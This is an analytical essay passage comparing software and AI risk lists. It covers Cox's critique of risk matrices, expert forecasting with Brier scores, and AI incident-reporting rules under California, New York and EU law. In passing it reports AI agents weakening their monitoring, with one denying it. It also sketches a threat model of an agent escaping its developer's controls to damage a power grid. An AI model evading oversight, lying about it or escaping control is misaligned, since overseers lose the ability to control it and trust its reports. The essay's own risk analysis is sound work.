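The evidence on coverage and order is good for MITRE's Top 25 but thinner for OWASP, because the KEV catalogue largely misses companies' own web applications.

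MITRE's counts also support the claim that the choice of data caused much of the lists' poor ranking. Exploitation in one period predicted exploitation in the next far better than list rank did. But ranking weaknesses only by attacks would probably have made the lists even later, because publishers would have had to wait for the attacks to happen.

### What AI lists share with software lists

AI risk lists also depend on old data. A news-based incident database can include a harm only after a journalist has recognised it, and fraud seems to have entered most general AI taxonomies late.

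AI categories are also broad enough to make a bad ranking look accurate, because the same incident can be counted under a higher or lower item. The Medicare breach, for example, fits either the second or the tenth item on OWASP's agent list.

Many contributors to OWASP's AI lists sell protection against the listed risks. Financial incentives matter less for the general taxonomies, but the experts in the 2025 Delphi study rated the severity of risks in their own fields, and people usually choose fields they consider important.

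Attackers adapt in both software and AI. Scammers who lose access to one voice-cloning tool can switch to another, much as attackers switched to other methods when PHP's safer settings blocked remote file inclusion. A ranking of attackers' methods goes out of date faster than a ranking of their goals, because fraudsters will still want money after their methods change.

### Where AI risks differ

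Some AI failures have no attacker, which could make them easier to predict. If a developer fixes one weakness, an attacker looks for another, but a confused coding agent that can't delete a database doesn't normally look for other ways to destroy it. An agent that works around obstacles to finish its task, as OpenAI's agents apparently did when they weakened their monitoring, is more like an attacker.

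AI capabilities also change quickly. In software, SQL injection still works for the same reason it did in 2003, so last year's attacks are a good guide to this year's. But a kind of harm that an AI model can't yet cause has no recorded cases, and the model's successor could cause many within a year. Nobody seems to have measured how well one year's AI incidents predict the next year's. Researchers could do this by correlating each category's counts in the AI Incident Database across successive years. MITRE's data allow the same calculation for software.

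AI risk has no agreed unit like the CVE record. A patch usually removes a software flaw, but a model might give a harmful answer to the same request one time in fifty, and an update could change that rate without anyone noticing. Incident databases don't provide a consistent unit, because a single incident can cover thousands of harmful images.

These differences make past cases a weaker guide for AI, though still of some use. They offer no guidance on harms that have no precedent.

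### A rare, severe harm

Suppose Risk A causes 1,000 incidents a year at $10,000 each, and Risk B has a 1% chance each year of costing $10 billion. A costs $10 million a year. B's expected cost is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year, ten times as much. The chance that five years of records contain no case of B is 0.99⁵, or 95%.

| | Risk A | Risk B, no case in five years | Risk B, one case in five years |
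| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of this record | – | 95% | 4.8% |
| Recorded incidents | 5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Incidents per year × average observed loss | $10 million | $0 | $2 billion |
| True expected loss per year | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Ranking by number of incidents puts A first whether or not B happens. Multiplying frequency by average observed severity doesn't give the right expected loss for B from any five-year record. If B hasn't happened, its frequency is zero and there is no severity to average, so A still comes first. If B happens once, this method puts B first but overstates its expected loss by a factor of 20.

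Longer records don't help in any useful time, because it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing B even once. Five years without a case rule out only a yearly chance above about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, B would cost $4.5 billion a year, so an empty record is compatible with B being trivial or hundreds of times worse than A.

The record becomes more useful if B requires several steps. Say an AI agent has to escape its developer's controls (a 50% chance each year), then reach a power grid (10%), then do serious damage there (20%). B's yearly chance is still 1%, but five years of records would have a 97% chance of including at least one escape. People could then check the estimate for the first step, though the later estimates would still be guesswork. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a tool in development called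 RISKEE, which similarly uses attack trees to break security attacks into steps.

### What Cox proved about ordinal ratings

Many organisations rate risks like B as low, medium or high instead of putting numbers on them. A risk matrix is a table that converts a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to use these tables, but that little research had tested whether they improve decisions. He analysed them mathematically and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

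They can also get the order backwards. For example, a two-level matrix might score probability and loss from 0 to 1 and count anything above 0.5 as high. Risks high on both get high priority, those high on only one get medium, and those low on both get low.

| Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The smaller risk gets the higher priority. The same happens among all risks whose probability and loss add up to 0.75, where every medium-priority risk is smaller than every low-priority one. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for cases like A and B, in which the more likely harm is the milder one. Cross-site scripting and insecure deserialization are another such case. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* repeats another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard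 reverses the order of two fuel leak hazards.

Cox also proved that any risk matrix meeting three conditions must give the bottom rating to every cell in its lowest frequency category, however severe the harm. The first condition is that every risk with the top rating must be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The lowest frequency category runs down to zero, so it always includes risks with almost no expected loss, and none of its cells can have the top rating. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the other two conditions. A slight increase in frequency or severity must never move a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top, and cells that represent similar amounts of risk must have the same rating. If a 1% chance falls in the lowest frequency category of such a matrix, B gets the lowest priority despite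 its $10 billion cost.

The theorem assumes a scale that starts at zero. If each category instead covered a factor of ten, with the lowest starting at 0.1%, the matrix could rate B high and still be consistent. But anyone drawing that matrix would need rough figures for frequency and loss, and could multiply those instead.

Julian Talbot, a risk management practitioner, agrees with most of Cox's findings but thinks their scope is limited. He argues that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs doesn't reflect real-world results, just as a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose doesn't reflect how people use the drug. He has a point, since a sensible analyst may notice a bad rating and override it. But the good decision then comes from the analyst rather than the matrix, and readers who see only the published rating can't tell when that has happened.

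Risk lists have the same problem when they combine ratings. Under OWASP's 2017 formula, A could get 3 for each likelihood factor and 1 for impact, and B the reverse. Both would score 3, because the formula treats B's impact as only three times A's, even though a single case of B costs a million times as much.

The Delphi study's average severity scores can mislead in the same way. A risk certain to cause level 3 harm and a risk with even chances of level 1 and level 5 would both average 3, although the second has a 50% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also published each risk's chance of catastrophe, which is more informative.

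### Expert judgement where no record exists

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on B before it happens, and assuming zero risk because the record is empty is also a poor judgement. Experts can use evidence that an incident count leaves out, such as laboratory tests of what a model can do or the history of similar technologies. They are sometimes right, as when OWASP's voters listed excessive agency in August 2023 despite having almost no cases.

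Nobody may ever be able to show that such a judgement is wrong. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of B at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Five years without a case would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.05, and it would take about 250 such years to favour it by ten to one. Until then, the first expert can keep B at the top of the list and credit good defences for the absence of cases, much as OWASP explained the low incident count for prompt injection. The second expert would be just as hard to correct, at least until B happens.

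This objection seems right to me as a criticism of undated warnings about B itself, but it doesn't rule out testing the experts.

They could forecast more common events that bear on B, such as agents escaping controls or evading monitoring. If an expert gives 20 such events a 30% chance each of happening within a year, about six should happen. If the events are independent and the forecasts are right, the chance that one or none happens is below 1%, so a single year of results could discredit the expert. Good forecasts of these events wouldn't prove that the 1% for B was right, but they would be a reason to prefer one expert over another.

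### Incident reports under the new laws

New laws require AI developers to report some incidents to governments, which could give list makers better data than news stories do.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (most capable general-purpose models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
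| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from disclosure | No public register |
| Regular summary | Yearly from 2027, anonymised | Yearly from 2028, anonymised | None required |

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

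- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

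A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost identical definitions (New York State Senate, *Definitions*).

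These thresholds exclude nearly everything in today's incident databases. Risk A would never have to be reported, no matter how many people lost $10,000. Replit's deleted database wouldn't qualify, and the Medicare breach would qualify only if it involved the relevant kind of deception. The closest match is when OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring and one of them denied it, but OpenAI would have to judge whether this showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The state reports will therefore mostly concern events like B, and the first summaries may contain few incidents or none.

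Outsiders will also learn little about the incidents that do qualify. California's summary will combine and anonymise the incidents the office has reviewed, according to the reporting rules on CounselStack, and the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the incident reports shared with lawmakers may be redacted.

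The New York State Senate's *Reporting* sets out similar limits for the state's summary. If both states report three incidents, readers may be unable to tell whether the total is three or six.

Large developers must also regularly send both states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential too, so if they contain probabilities, only officials could check them against later incidents.

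New York's rules could become more useful, because the new office may consider additional publication requirements, including for information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. Without naming companies, the office could publish counts by type and severity, with the month of each incident and a shared code for incidents also reported to California. That would be enough to check a list's coverage and, once there were enough cases, its ranking.

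The EU's threshold is much lower, since a single death or serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident. The reports are also more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is close to the post-mortem data that Tanya Janca wanted for the OWASP Top 10. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file one. But the reports go to the authorities, so outside list makers can't use them unless the authorities release data from them.

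A separate EU rule covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. These systems cause many of the everyday harms that the state laws leave out. It is unclear whether anyone has to report under the rule yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the reporting duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in those products.

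The same regulation requires the AI Office to publish its decisions against companies whose AI systems it supervises, and to name the companies. Some incidents may become public that way, but only those that led to enforcement, so they would be a poor sample of all incidents.

### Lists that people could check

An AI risk list could name an event, a period and a probability, as EPSS does. The publisher would also need to say in advance how the forecasts will be scored and who will decide whether each event happened. A common choice is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

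The invented example below compares a list with a baseline that uses only how often each kind of event happened in previous years.

| Event within the year | List | Baseline | Happened? | List's score | Baseline's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer confirms that its agent deleted a customer's live data | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Attackers plant a backdoor in a widely used AI package | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
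| An agent breaks into another organisation's system unprompted | 40% | 50% | No | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| One AI incident causes over $1 billion in damage | 5% | 1% | No | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

The list's average score is 0.07 and the baseline's is 0.14. Lower is better, so the experts improved on the baseline. Without a baseline, a publisher could get an excellent score by predicting things that happen every month. MITRE's list would have failed this kind of comparison.

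The method's main weakness is that scoring can't settle disputes about rare disasters, for the same reason that five years without one can't. In the last row, the two forecasts differ by a factor of five, but their scores differ by only 0.0024.

Forecasters have already tried estimating the probability of AI risks by specific dates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various disasters. For outcomes too distant to check, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Success at this shows how well participants understand one another, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate, because the whole group can be wrong.

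The tournament's short-term questions did show people that their forecasts were wrong. Superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The question was about capability, not harm, but anyone who had planned for slow progress because of those forecasts had a clear reason to reconsider.

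The 2025 Delphi study is the closest thing to a general AI risk list that can be checked, but it includes no earlier events that could reveal a mistake before its 2030 deadline.

Companies may soon make some dated forecasts. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. However, each company defines its own risk levels. It also has to publish only a summary of its safety framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never be able to see the forecast or score it.

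If developers prevent an event because it was on a list, the list scores worse even though it was useful. The Delphi study's separate forecasts with and without further safeguards don't fully solve this, because only the forecast for the scenario that happens can be checked. Publishers could reduce the problem by including some events that their readers have little power to prevent.

Someone other than the publisher should also judge the outcomes. If publishers labeled cases as freely as OWASP does in its incident tracker, they could count almost any forecast as correct.

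Harms like B would fit better in a separate part of the list, each with a rough probability, an estimate of the possible loss, and examples of more common events that would raise or lower that probability. Ranking them with harms like A would hide how much less anyone knows about them.
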